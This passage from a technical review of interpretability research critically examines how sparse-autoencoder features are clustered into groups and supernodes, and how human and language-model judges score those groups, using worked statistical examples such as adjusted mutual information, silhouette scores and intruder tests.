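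The clusters fit that expectation. When Li and colleagues asked for two clusters, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. When they asked for three, the prose features split into one cluster for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers. They also used counts to name the clusters. For each block of text in 10,000 documents, they recorded which cluster had the largest share of its features active, then compared this with the part of the text collection the document came from.

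To compare these clusters with the geometry, the researchers clustered the same features again by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. They measured the agreement between the two clusterings with adjusted mutual information (AMI). Mutual information is how much knowing a feature's cluster in one clustering reduces uncertainty about its cluster in the other. Some agreement arises by chance, and more arises when there are many clusters. In the extreme case where one clustering gives each feature its own cluster, knowing that cluster identifies the feature and so determines its cluster in any other clustering.

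AMI corrects for this, a problem that Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2010), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, studied in detail. A common version is

AMI = (MI − E) / (H − E)

Here MI is the mutual information, E is its expected value for random divisions with the same cluster sizes, and H is the average entropy of the two divisions. Entropy measures the uncertainty about a feature's cluster. AMI is 1 for identical divisions and about 0 for chance agreement.

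For example, suppose two researchers each divide 100 features into two equal halves, and agree on 80 of them. The mutual information between their groupings is 0.278 bits, compared with about 0.007 bits expected by chance, and the average entropy is 1 bit. The AMI is then (0.278 − 0.007) / (1 − 0.007) ≈ 0.27. Two groupings can therefore agree on most features and still have a fairly low AMI.

In another test, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's co-activation cluster from its decoder direction. They used 80% of the features for training and the rest for testing, and weighted each cluster equally when computing accuracy so that large clusters would not dominate the score.

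The researchers compared both results with chance baselines. For AMI, they randomly shuffled the labels from the direction-based clusters. For the classifier, they replaced the decoder directions with random ones. With phi as the measure of co-activation, the real AMI was 954 standard deviations above its baseline, and the real accuracy was 74 standard deviations above its own.

### What 954 standard deviations can show

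Such large numbers rule out the possibility that decoder directions are unrelated to co-activation. Li and colleagues conclude that the clusters are real, which is fair if "real" means that clusters found using one kind of information also appear in the other. But their null hypothesis was that co-active features are spread evenly through the space of directions, and rejecting it leaves many other possibilities open.

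These tests can give high scores even when the features form a smooth gradient with no gaps. Suppose 16,000 features were spaced evenly along a line from pure code to pure prose, and neighbours had similar directions and were active in similar documents. Asked for two clusters, both kinds of clustering would cut the line near the middle. The AMI would be high, and the classifier would be right about nearly every feature. Yet features just either side of the cut would be almost identical, so there would be no natural border between code and prose.

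The number of standard deviations is also a poor measure of how strong the match is. With thousands of features, the average agreement hardly varies from one shuffle of the labels to the next. If the AMI had a standard deviation of 0.0001 across shuffles, a real AMI of only 0.095 would be about 950 standard deviations above chance. As with the z-score above, a large value mainly shows that the relationship is not zero.

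Li and colleagues came closer to testing for clumps when they checked whether the decoder directions are more concentrated than a smooth Gaussian cloud with the same overall shape. This is a harder test than a comparison with random directions, because the real cloud is much wider in some directions than in others, and a clustering algorithm can cut a long, smooth cloud in two. They found the directions strongly clustered by this measure. They call the middle layers especially clustered but also say that the clustering score is lower there, which is confusing. The measure covers the cloud as a whole, so it cannot show that any border between clusters is in the right place.

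The borders of the clusters also depended on the measure of co-activation. All five measures produced a cluster for code and mathematics, but the other clusters differed. Phi gave the best match with the decoder directions, which is a reason to prefer it for predicting geometry. The match doesn't show that phi groups features correctly, especially given how it treats broad and narrow features.

The clusters are also much larger than supernodes. Dividing 16,000 features into three clusters puts over 5,000 in each on average, while a supernode such as "Texas" may have only a handful. Li and colleagues limit their claim to clusters at a coarse enough scale. At a finer scale, they found that features with similar directions tend to have higher phi coefficients, though less so in layer 0 than in layer 12. This supports using either measure to find features that are likely to be related, but not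 to decide where a small group should end.

### Feature families

In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) had earlier looked for much smaller groups, which they called feature families. Each family has a general "parent" feature and several more specific "children". They trained their SAEs on vectors that an OpenAI embedding model produced for whole abstracts of scientific papers (about 272,000 from astronomy and 153,000 from machine learning), rather than on the internal activity of a language model.

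The researchers began with features whose written descriptions predicted their activity well. For each pair, they measured the strength of the link by dividing the number of abstracts activating both features by the number activating one of them, and they ignored links below 0.1. They then built a maximum spanning tree, the set of links with the highest total strength that connects the features without forming a loop. One way to build such a tree is to add links from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would close a loop.

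Suppose "galaxies" has a link of 0.9 to "spiral galaxies" and one of 0.8 to "galaxy mergers", and the link between those two is 0.2. The tree keeps the two strong links and drops the weak one. The method then points each link from the more frequent feature to the less frequent one, which makes "galaxies" the parent. A family is a feature with no link pointing to it, plus every feature reachable from it by following the links.

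O'Neill and colleagues then removed the parents and repeated the process, for three rounds in total, and discarded near-duplicate families. The repetition lets families overlap, which avoids one problem with spectral clustering. But a tree still drops links, so a feature with several parents could lose its links to some of them.

The researchers tested whether features in the same family were active together more often than features from different families. In the smallest astronomy dictionary, co-activation was typically about five times as high within families as between them. This ratio fell to 2.0 in the largest astronomy dictionary. For machine learning, it fell from 8.4 in the smallest dictionary to 1.8 in the largest. When the researchers took the strength of activity into account, the ratio was only 0.89 and 1.07 in two of the three machine-learning dictionaries, so family members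 there were hardly more alike than other features.

A ratio above 1 is also partly a result of the method, because the researchers used the same co-activation to choose the members and to judge them. Even if features were active at random, selecting the pairs that coincided most would give a ratio above 1.

The pattern inside the families is more informative because the method does not directly require it. In a true hierarchy, children should often be active with their parent but rarely with each other. The hierarchy was clear in the smallest astronomy dictionary, where parents and children were active together about 11 times as often as two children were. It was almost absent in the largest machine-learning dictionary, where the ratio was only 1.2.

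O'Neill and colleagues also had GPT-4o write a description of each family and predict which abstracts would activate it. The typical F1 was between 0.73 and 0.86, depending on the dictionary. They called a family clean if both its F1 and the correlation between prediction and activity were at least 0.8. Between 23% and 41% of features belonged to a clean family.

A family counts as "clean" here if its description predicts activity well, even if the family leaves out other features that the description covers. The researchers also drew their test cases from strong activations, so the test provides little evidence about weaker ones, where a family's boundaries are most likely to be unclear.

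### Leaving features unclustered

HDBSCAN is a clustering algorithm that groups features in regions where they lie close together and labels the rest as noise, rather than forcing every feature into a cluster. The researcher sets a minimum cluster size instead of the number of clusters.

In one team's test on decoder directions from Gemma-2-2B dictionaries, HDBSCAN labelled over 90% of features as noise in every layer. It clustered a larger share of features in GPT-2 Small, but still only about 35% in the best layer.

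Some of the clusters that formed were easy to recognise. One had 17 features for words such as "northern" and "southern". Another had seven features for days of the week and one for "yesterday", while a third gathered different uses of the word "side". The team chose these examples because they were interesting, so the examples do not show how good a typical cluster is.

HDBSCAN may have labeled so many features as noise for several reasons. Many features may have no close relatives, as Shen and colleagues' graph suggests. Features can also be related without having similar directions, as when they cover different parts of a continuous concept. In spaces with many dimensions, the distances between points also tend to be similar, which makes dense regions hard to find. A "noise" label therefore shows only that HDBSCAN found no dense region around a feature under the chosen settings, not that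 the feature belongs to no group.

### A simple baseline that did better

A statistical score can look high when a clustering has found very little. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) gives an example from a study of 2,048 features in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. The study used about 79,000 tokens of text generated from templates for code, web addresses, e-mails and several languages.

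For each feature, researchers drew a graph of the 30 tokens that appeared most often near its strong activations, and linked tokens that appeared near each other. They then grouped the features into ten clusters based on how similar their graphs were. They reasoned that two features with different tokens might still share a pattern, such as words inside brackets.

Each feature was given a rough type, such as "symbolic" for punctuation and digits or "alphabetic" for letters. The clusters were then scored by purity, the share of features whose type matches the most common type in their cluster. The graph method scored 0.760 and clustering by decoder direction scored 0.754. A simpler method, which compared how often each token appeared near each feature's strong activations, scored 0.854.

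Even the graph method's purity of 0.760 is less impressive than it sounds. Symbolic features were the most common type in nine of the ten clusters. Clustering by decoder direction produced no mainly alphabetic cluster, and its purity of 0.754 appears to be the share of symbolic features in the sample. If so, putting all 2,048 features in one cluster would also score 0.754, less than one percentage point below the graph method.

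Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues argue that the graphs add something to the simpler methods, because the graphs produced one mainly alphabetic cluster and decoder directions produced none. But only 52% of that cluster's features were alphabetic, and comparing token counts separated alphabetic features better. The clusters barely changed when the researchers restarted the algorithm from different random points, so stability alone does not show that clusters are informative.

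### Grouping by role in a computation

All these methods describe features across many texts, but each supernode in an attribution graph is meant to act as a single step in producing an answer. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore clusters units by the role they play on a set of prompts. The units are MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but the same steps could apply to sparse features.

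For each neuron and prompt, they compute an attribution profile, which has two parts:

- Input attribution estimates how much each token in the prompt contributes to the neuron's activation. It multiplies the token's input vector by the rate at which the neuron's activation changes with that input.
- Output contribution estimates how much the neuron raises or lowers the score of each likely next token. It multiplies the neuron's activation by the rate at which the token's score changes with it.

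On the Dallas prompt, a neuron's profile might show that the neuron depends mostly on "Dallas" and raises the score of "Austin". Researchers usually look at the texts that most activate a neuron and the tokens it directly promotes. This evidence can miss such a role because it focuses on the place where the neuron is active. Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explained neurons' activity well only in the first three layers. Neurons in early layers also often had their largest effect on tokens much later in the text.

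Arora and colleagues compare two neurons on a prompt by computing the cosine similarity of their input attributions and the cosine similarity of their output contributions. They set negative values to zero and combine the two similarities with the harmonic mean, 2xy/(x + y), which is high only if both are high. They then average the result over the prompts where both neurons appear.

| Input similarity | Output similarity | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean, with negatives set to zero |
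|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The last row could describe two neurons that both respond to "Dallas", one raising the score of "Austin" and the other lowering it. Grouping neurons by what activates them would put these two together, but treating them as one step would hide that their effects largely cancel. Arora and colleagues then apply spectral clustering to the similarity table.

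Earlier work had grouped such units by hand, so researchers had no agreed standard for a good cluster. Arora and colleagues proposed that neurons in a cluster should have similar profiles, that clusters should not be too unequal in size, and that neurons with opposite effects on the output should not share a cluster.

### The silhouette score

They measured the similarity of profiles within clusters with the silhouette score. For one neuron, let a be its average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Its score is

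s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is near 1 if the neuron is much closer to its own cluster, about 0 if it lies on the border between two clusters, and negative if it is closer to another cluster. If a is 0.4 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A whole clustering's score is the average over all its members.

On prompts about state capitals, the chosen method scored 0.07 with 16 clusters and 0.19 with 64. A neuron with a score of 0.07 is 7% closer to its own cluster than to the next nearest one, and a score of 0.19 means it is 19% closer. By a common rule of thumb, average scores above 0.7 indicate strong clusters, above 0.5 reasonable ones and above 0.25 weak ones, so both results are below the threshold for even weak clusters.

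This rule is too strict for data with many dimensions, where distances tend to be similar. The score also works best for compact, rounded clusters, so it can be low for clusters with clear borders but irregular shapes. Still, Arora and colleagues measured distances with the same kind of profile they used to form the clusters, which should raise the score. The low values suggest that many neurons lie near a border and could almost as easily belong to a neighbouring cluster.

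Arora and colleagues compared nine combinations of algorithm and similarity measure, but none used shuffled profiles, so it is harder to say how much better than chance the clusters are. Their method clearly beat ordinary k-means, which scored −0.06 with 16 clusters and 0.02 with 64, but this comparison does not show how high a score the method would give to profiles with no real groups.

### Choosing between tight and balanced clusters

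The chosen method did not have the highest silhouette score. These are four of the nine combinations, each with 64 clusters:

| Method | Silhouette score | Variation in cluster size | Pairs with opposite effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, normalised Laplacian (chosen) | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.0% |
| Harmonic mean, unnormalised Laplacian | 0.20 | 3.05 | 11.7% |
| Ordinary mean with negatives set to zero, unnormalised Laplacian | 0.27 | 2.04 | 5.2% |
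| k-means on the combined profiles | 0.02 | 4.16 | 10.3% |

The variation in size is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their average. If clusters have ten neurons on average, a value of 0.39 means sizes typically differ from ten by about four. A value of 2.04 means a standard deviation of about 20, which is possible only if a few clusters are very large and most are small.

A clustering can get a high silhouette score by splitting off a few distant outliers and leaving almost everything else in one large cluster. Most neurons are then far from every other cluster, which raises the average score, but the large cluster explains very little. Arora and colleagues therefore accepted a somewhat lower silhouette score to get more balanced clusters, which makes sense if a person has to read the resulting graph. But the model's own steps need not use similar numbers of neurons,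 so balance is not evidence that the clusters match the model's computation.

The 0.0% figure for opposite effects is largely a result of the method's design, because the harmonic mean gives two neurons a similarity of zero on any prompt where their output contributions point in opposing directions. The normalised Laplacian also helps, since the same similarity measure gave 11.7% without it.

Arora and colleagues chose the number of clusters by hand, using 64 for the state capitals and 20 for a set of prompts about medical advice. The silhouette score can help with this choice, but the comparison covered only two cluster counts, and the score rose from 0.07 to 0.19 between them, so it gives no reason to stop at 64. Shilov and colleagues used the Leiden clustering algorithm, which has a setting for how finely to divide the data. They ran it at six settings because no single one suited every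 mechanism, then pooled the results and treated each group only as a candidate for further tests. This allows groups of different sizes to overlap, but the evidence for each group has to come from those later tests.

The Dallas prompt shows why the level of detail matters. In earlier work on the same model, researchers had sorted neurons by hand into separate groups that included "Dallas" and "Texas". The automatic method instead produced a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas", and no other cluster in that graph had Texas in its label. Clusters for other states had similar labels, such as "Oklahoma Tulsa". Neurons for a city and its state may be grouped together because they depend on the same word in the prompt and favour the same answer. But the example is interesting because recognising the city and working out its state are separate steps, and the cluster merges them. None of the three criteria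 would reveal this problem, because the merged cluster can be moderate in size and contain neurons with similar profiles and no opposite effects.

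## Human reading of features and groups

Researchers made most published supernodes by reading features and grouping them by hand. A reader can catch mistakes that a clustering score misses, such as the "Dallas Texas" cluster, which merges a city with its state. But reading is slow, and it can make a feature look simpler than it is.

### How researchers label and group features

To interpret a feature, a researcher usually starts with the texts that activate it most strongly and the output tokens it most promotes or suppresses. Ameisen and colleagues found input features and output features easiest to label. Input features respond to a particular word or closely related words and are common in early layers. Output features promote particular words and are common in late layers. Features in the middle layers are often more abstract, so researchers may also look at their connections to other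 features.

Ameisen and colleagues sometimes began with labels from a language model but generally found human labels more reliable. Arora and colleagues later found that one expert's descriptions scored no better on average than a language model's, although the scorer was also a language model.

The researcher then selects nodes from the graph and groups them into named supernodes. Each node is one feature at one token position, so a feature active at three positions appears three times. Ameisen and colleagues generally want the members of a supernode to promote each other and push later nodes in the same direction. A supernode can still be broad. Their supernode for Michael Jordan contains the "synergy" feature described earlier, features for the name "Michael", a feature for the full name and features for other celebrities.

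Hand-made groups usually cover a small part of a graph. Patel and colleagues collected 15 human-annotated graphs, which averaged about 34 grouped features and between six and seven groups each. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) describes a hand-annotated graph of the Dallas prompt with 21 features in five supernodes. Those features carry about 30% of the influence from the prompt to the output, compared with 53% for the 458 features that an automatic method grouped.

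The estimate that grouping one graph takes one to two hours is informal. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post about Birardi and Paulo's method, traces the two-hour figure to a podcast. At that rate, hand annotation still cannot keep up. *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a 2025 overview by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others, reports that people had already generated more than 7,000 graphs on the public site Neuronpedia. Annotating them all would take 7,000 to 14,000 hours.

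Another researcher might also group the same graph differently. Lindsey and colleagues call their simplified diagrams "subjectively determined", and there seems to be no published measurement of how closely two people's supernodes agree. This would not be hard to measure. Two researchers could group the same graph separately, then compute the adjusted mutual information between their groupings to see how far they agree beyond chance. Without such a measurement, researchers can't tell how much a typical supernode reflects the model rather than the judgment of the person who drew it.

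### How the choice of texts changes a feature's apparent meaning

The texts that activate a feature most are a small and unusual sample of the texts that activate it at all, so reading only those can mislead. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this in BERT, an early language model from Google. The top sentences for a single neuron, such as neuron 221, could suggest one simple concept in one dataset and a different one in another. The same thing happened with directions that combine many neurons, so the problem may well extend to sparse features, which are also directions.

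Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activation vectors and partly to common text collections, each of which covers only a small part of possible English. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on legal texts, 3 on song lyrics and 0 on everything else. In a collection of court reports and recipes, its top examples would all be legal texts, so a reader would label the neuron "law". The same reader would label it "songs" if the collection contained lyrics and recipes instead.

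Combining the collections would not solve this. If there are at least 20 legal texts, the top 20 examples will all be legal, and the reader will not see the lyrics unless they also look at weaker activations.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the illusion may not apply to some neurons. It studies neurons that promote one particular next token, which may behave more consistently than the neurons in BERT. Each neuron's top examples came from at least two of the smaller text collections that make up the Pile, so a pattern is less likely to reflect a single source. But the paper left weaker activations for future work, so it would have missed the lyrics in the example above.

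Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators read each set of sentences, a precaution that researchers studying supernodes do not seem to have taken. But the annotators judged single neurons and directions, so even this study does not measure how well annotators agree about groups.

### When a feature misses cases that its label covers

Top examples also cannot show where a feature fails to activate. Even if all of a feature's top examples are harmful requests, the feature may fail to activate on many other harmful requests.

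Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested how reliably features activate on texts similar to those that already activate them. For each feature, they took 15 texts that activated it, including the ten that did so most strongly, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts like them. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. GPT-4.1-mini saw the examples but no description of the feature, so a badly worded description could not cause a low score.

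Researchers sampled 10,000 features from a dictionary of about a million for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and tested 2,061 of them. Of these, 1,347 had an automated interpretation score of at least 0.9, meaning that a language model could predict the feature's activity well from a written description of it. But 82 of the 1,347, or about 6%, were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 were active on at most a fifth.

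Low sensitivity could simply mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written poor imitations. To check, the researchers showed people a feature's real examples together with one more text, without revealing where that text came from:

| Source of the extra text | Number of texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written for this feature, but failed to activate it | 62 | 79% rated indistinguishable from the examples |
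| Another real example for this feature | 24 | 83% rated indistinguishable from the examples |
| Written for a different feature | 16 | all rated weakly related or unrelated |

To human readers, the texts that failed to activate a feature looked almost as good as the real examples. This is convincing evidence that the gaps are in the features rather than the test.

The frequency of such gaps is less certain. The researchers excluded almost 80% of the sampled features, which were either too rare or did not respond reliably to shortened versions of their own examples. The 6% therefore applies only to the remaining features, which are probably simpler than most. The new texts also closely resembled the old ones, whereas a label such as "harmful requests" covers a much wider range, so a feature could pass this test and still fail to respond to many of the cases its label implies.

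Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, which also tend to have more absorption. A group of features may or may not cover the examples that its individual features miss. Suppose two features labelled "Texas" are each active on half of all mentions of the state. The group covers every mention if they are active on opposite halves, but only half of the mentions if they are active on the same half. The top examples of both features could look the same in either case. A researcher would have to measure the sensitivity of the whole group to tell these cases apart.

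### When the nearby words do not explain the activity

Readers tend to look for an explanation in the highlighted token and the words around it, which Arora and colleagues call locality bias. If a feature is active on "it" in a recipe because "bread" appeared 40 tokens earlier, a reader who sees only a short extract might conclude that the feature detects pronouns.

Their result that eight preceding tokens are enough only in the first three layers comes from a test of 128 random neurons per layer. They found each neuron's 20 strongest examples in the first 128 tokens of 1,000 web documents, then estimated how much of the activation came from the tokens immediately before it. After the third layer, nearby tokens explained less and less of the activation. Because each document was cut to 128 tokens, the test could not detect dependence on text further back than that.

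To measure how far away a neuron's effects appear, the researchers looked in 100 documents for the first-layer neuron that contributed most to each correct next token. More than half the time, that neuron was active at an earlier position than the one they were examining.

These measurements concern neurons, and sparse features could behave differently, but Tian and colleagues found a similar problem with features. When they cut examples down to the active token and ten tokens on either side, many features no longer responded to their own examples. A reader who saw only the short extract would be missing context that those features depend on.

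### A feature that seems to detect "is"

A label based on one prompt can also fit by accident. Birardi and Paulo describe a feature in Gemma-2-2B that is active only on the final "is" of the Dallas prompt. A reader with no other evidence might conclude that it detects that word.

They tested it on five more prompts, which a language model had written to vary the concepts while keeping a similar sentence structure. Their diagram marks the feature's activity as follows:

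| Prompt | Active on | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" | "is" | 3.6 |
| "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas" | none marked | |
| "The capital city of Texas is Austin" | "is" | 26.3 |
| "A state in the United States is Texas" | none marked | |
| A sentence defining a capital as a state's seat of government | "as", before "the seat of government" | 17.0 |
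| | "the", before "seat of government" | 20.9 |
| | "is", before "the capital city" | 29.9 |
| | "the", before "capital city" | 62.9 |
| "The state in which a city is located is the state containing" | none marked | |

The feature activates most strongly just before the word "capital". Birardi and Paulo conclude that it signals that this word comes next, and they label it "Say (capital)". The feature does not detect the word "is", which appears in three of the new prompts without any marked activity.

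This label fits much better than the first guess, but not perfectly. In the sentence about Austin, the active "is" comes directly before the name of a capital rather than the word "capital". In the definition, only the last of the four active words comes directly before "capital". A broader label, such as "about to refer to a capital", would fit every row of the table, though six sentences are too few to be sure.

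A feature that promotes the names of capitals and one that promotes the word "capital" belong in different supernodes, although a reader could easily give them almost the same label. The right answer to the Dallas prompt is "Austin", so the first feature would help the model answer correctly, while the second would push it towards a wrong answer.

### Testing whether people see a group as one topic

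Researchers faced a similar problem with topic models long before sparse autoencoders. A topic model finds sets of words that tend to occur in the same documents and gives each word a probability within each topic. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested whether people could recognise these sets as topics.

In a task called word intrusion, a person sees six words in random order and picks the one that does not belong. Five are the most probable words in a topic. The sixth, the intruder, is improbable in that topic but probable in another, so that it does not stand out just by being rare. In the set "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people choose "apple". If a topic has no clear theme, people have to guess, and they find the intruder about one time in six.

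A topic's score, which Chang and colleagues call model precision, is the share of people who find the intruder:

precision = (number who choose the true intruder) / (number of people asked)

Eight paid workers judged each set. The researchers tested three kinds of topic model with 50, 100 or 150 topics each, using about 8,400 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. They removed proper nouns because early versions of the task required too much encyclopedic knowledge.

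Some topics were easy to recognise, such as one with the words "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting". Another contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the topic model had included it in the topic. If eight people guessed at random among six words, seven or more would agree on the same word only about once in 7,000 tries. The workers clearly shared an idea of the topic that differed from the model's grouping.

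Chang and colleagues measured each model's fit by how well it predicted the words in documents it had not seen. Surprisingly, models that predicted better tended to have less readable topics. The correlated topic model usually predicted best, but people found its topics the hardest to recognise. The researchers suggest that finer topics are less useful to people.

The test may explain part of this result. The correlated topic model allows for topics that often occur together, so an intruder from a closely related topic could be hard to spot. But the overall result agrees with the synthetic tests of sparse autoencoders described earlier, in which good reconstruction did not mean the features were right.

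Researchers could use the same task on supernodes. A person would see the top texts for six features, five from one supernode and one from elsewhere in the graph, and would try to pick out the odd one. In ordinary reading, the person judging a group has often made it and already knows its name. An intrusion test would remove that advantage, and giving it to several people would show how far they agree.

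The task would still test only coherence, not scope or joint function, and the result would depend on which intruder is chosen. A feature for Oklahoma would test the group's boundary much better than a feature for tennis, which would be easy to pick out.

### Reading as a source of hypotheses

Researchers do not usually present hand-made groups as proof of how a model works. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe attribution graphs as a way to generate hypotheses, which researchers can then test by intervening on the model. Errors in labels do less harm if these tests can expose them. Ameisen and colleagues found that even imperfect labels let them find significant structure in their graphs.

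Interventions are a fair test of hand-made groups only if researchers don't adjust the groups to suit the results. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of their interventions, which is a strength of their method. In Birardi and Paulo's later swap tests, hand-made groups performed about as well as automatic ones. The case is weaker for a supernode that appears in a published diagram but nobody has tested.

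People can also use evidence that simple automated pipelines ignore. Patel and colleagues point out that human readers consider the prompt and the surrounding features, and often work backwards through the graph from the output. On arithmetic, Patel and colleagues' own pipeline produced labels too coarse to capture the structure that earlier work had found.

Ameisen and colleagues had studied addition in much finer detail. They plotted each feature's activity across all two-digit addition problems instead of relying on top examples. They could then distinguish, for example, a feature for sums close to 92 from one that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. Within that set of problems, the plots describe a feature's activity completely, so the reader does not have to guess about weak activations or missed cases. Such a complete plot is possible only because the set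 is small, and researchers could not make one covering every sentence about Texas.

Even a complete description of a feature may not describe the method the model uses. *The Circuits Research Landscape* cites evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead show separate features for particular combinations of numbers, like entries in a lookup table. The overview attributes this to transcoder training, which rewards preserving information but not geometry. A researcher could therefore label and group these features correctly and still misunderstand how the model adds.

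## Scoring by language models

People read too slowly to check dictionaries with millions of features, so researchers often use a language model instead. The model either picks out a text that does not belong or uses a written description to predict which texts activate a feature. Researchers first used both tests on single features and have since adapted description tests to groups.

### Finding the intruder

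Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the word intrusion task from topic models. They build each question as follows:

1. Sort the texts that activate a feature by strength and divide them into ten equal bands.
2. Choose one band at random and take four texts from it, each 32 tokens long, with the active tokens highlighted.
3. Add an intruder, a text that activates some other feature but not this one, and highlight a similar number of random tokens in it.
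4. Ask the judge which of the five texts is the intruder.

A feature's score is the share of correct answers, averaged over the bands. Random guessing scores 20%. The method doesn't use written descriptions of features, so a bad description cannot lower the score. A feature can also pass when its meaning is obvious to a reader but hard to put into words.

The researchers tested SAEs trained on SmolLM2, an open model with 135 million parameters. They acted as judges themselves and found the intruder 65% of the time across 56 features. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 answered questions about the same features, and the rank correlation between its scores and the researchers' scores was 0.85.

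In a smaller check on 40 features, two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, and Claude's scores had correlations of 0.86 and 0.69 with theirs. These figures are rough because each person saw only three to five questions per feature, but they suggest that a capable model can replace a person on this task. The model does need to be capable, since Llama 3.1 8B scored 27%.

The bands also let researchers test whether a feature means the same thing when it is weakly active as when it is strongly active. Paulo and Belrose took all five texts from one feature, but drew the "intruder" from a different band than the other four. If strength made no difference to meaning, the judge, Llama 3.1 70B, would be right about 20% of the time. It found the intruder 51% of the time when four texts came from the strongest band and one from the weakest. With four weak texts and one strong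 one, it was right only around 13% of the time, perhaps because the strong text looked the most typical of the five. These results are consistent with the Golden Gate Bridge example, where the feature's label fitted its weak activations only loosely.

The intruder test is also surprisingly lenient towards mixed features. Suppose half of a feature's texts concern Texas and half concern tennis, and the intruder is a recipe. A sensible judge looks for the text that has no partner:

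| Split of the four activating texts | Probability | Chance of finding the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| All on one topic | 1/8 | 100% |
| Three and one | 1/2 | 50% |
| Two and two | 3/8 | 100% |

The judge would be right 75% of the time, which is above the human average on real features. A high score therefore doesn't show that a feature has only one meaning. The same would be true of a group with two unrelated themes.

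### Predicting activity from a description

The more common test starts with a description. One language model reads texts that activate the feature and summarises what they have in common. A second model, the judge, sees only the summary and tries to predict the feature's activity on other texts. Paulo and Belrose list three versions:

- In simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the feature is active on each token. Researchers then compute the correlation between predicted and real activity.
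- In detection, the judge says whether a text activates the feature anywhere.
- In fuzzing, the judge sees a text with some tokens highlighted and says whether those tokens activate the feature.

Detection and fuzzing need much less compute than simulation, and their difficulty depends on the texts that do not activate the feature. Suppose a feature responds only to Texas but is described as "US states". The test uses 50 activating texts and 50 random ones, one of which mentions Ohio. A judge that follows the description gets 99 of the 100 right. If all 50 of the non-activating texts mentioned Ohio or Oklahoma, the same description would score 50%. A test with random texts can show that a description is roughly on topic, but it gives little evidence about whether the description's boundaries are right.

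### Grouping features automatically

Patel and colleagues' pipeline, which sorts features by their descriptions, is the most direct attempt to extend these tests to supernodes. The groups GPT-5 mini makes depend a good deal on the researchers' instructions. In all three phases, the model receives the descriptions, the original prompt and the three most likely next tokens.

In the first phase, GPT-5 mini must separate features that promote a word from features that respond to it, so "say Texas" and "Texas" cannot share a group. It may also leave features ungrouped, and should do so with features for prepositions, punctuation and other grammar. In the second phase, it assigns the remaining features and rarely creates new groups.

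The third phase dissolves groups named after grammar, drops irrelevant ones and moves features for the wrong sense of a word into a fallback group. On the Dallas prompt, a feature for "capital" in the financial sense would go there instead of with the features for capital cities. The whole process costs about five cents for a heavily pruned graph and about 60 cents for a dense one.

Showing the model the prompt and the likely answers helps it choose a useful level of detail, but can also bias how it interprets the features. A model shown the answer "Austin" could be more likely to interpret a vague feature as "Texas". Patel and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling GPT-5 mini to base group names on the descriptions and not on the prompt. They did not run the pipeline without the prompt to measure its effect.

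### Scoring the groups

To score a group, Patel and colleagues first have a language model describe each member, then have another call to a model combine those descriptions into one for the whole group. They use the combined description in two tests:

- In feature detection, the judge sees ten feature descriptions and picks the one that belongs to a member of the group. Guessing gives 10%.
- In text detection, the judge sees ten texts and picks the five that activate members of the group. Guessing gives 50%.

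The wrong answer choices come from features in the same graph that belong to no group. The researchers ran each question with five random selections and averaged the results, giving every graph equal weight.

They compared the automatic groups with those that people had made for 15 graphs of Gemma-2-2B:

| Groups | Features per group | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
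| Automatic, 50 most influential features | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, 100 most influential features | 7.1 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Automatic, 200 most influential features | 11.6 | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, whole graph | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | | 10% | 50% |

Both the human and the automatic groups score far above random ones. A text detection score of about 82% means that the judge usually finds four of the five correct texts. Random groups are a good control because their features come from the same graphs, so the result shows that the sorted groups share something beyond a connection to the same prompt.

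The automatic groups scored 14 points higher than the human ones on feature detection, even when the groups were of similar size, but had no advantage on text detection. Other judges, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar results. With them, the automatic groups for whole graphs stayed about 27 points ahead on feature detection, while the human groups led by about one point or less on text detection.

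Several of the 15 graphs are also similar to one another. Three come from prompts about the same fact about Michael Jordan in English, French and Spanish, three from analogies about Mexico, and two from prompts for the season after spring. In three others, such as "The keys on the cabinet", the model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. Features for singular and plural subjects are probably important to that choice, but the pipeline's instructions discourage grouping features by grammar. Leaving such features ungrouped would not directly lower either score.

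### What the group scores leave out

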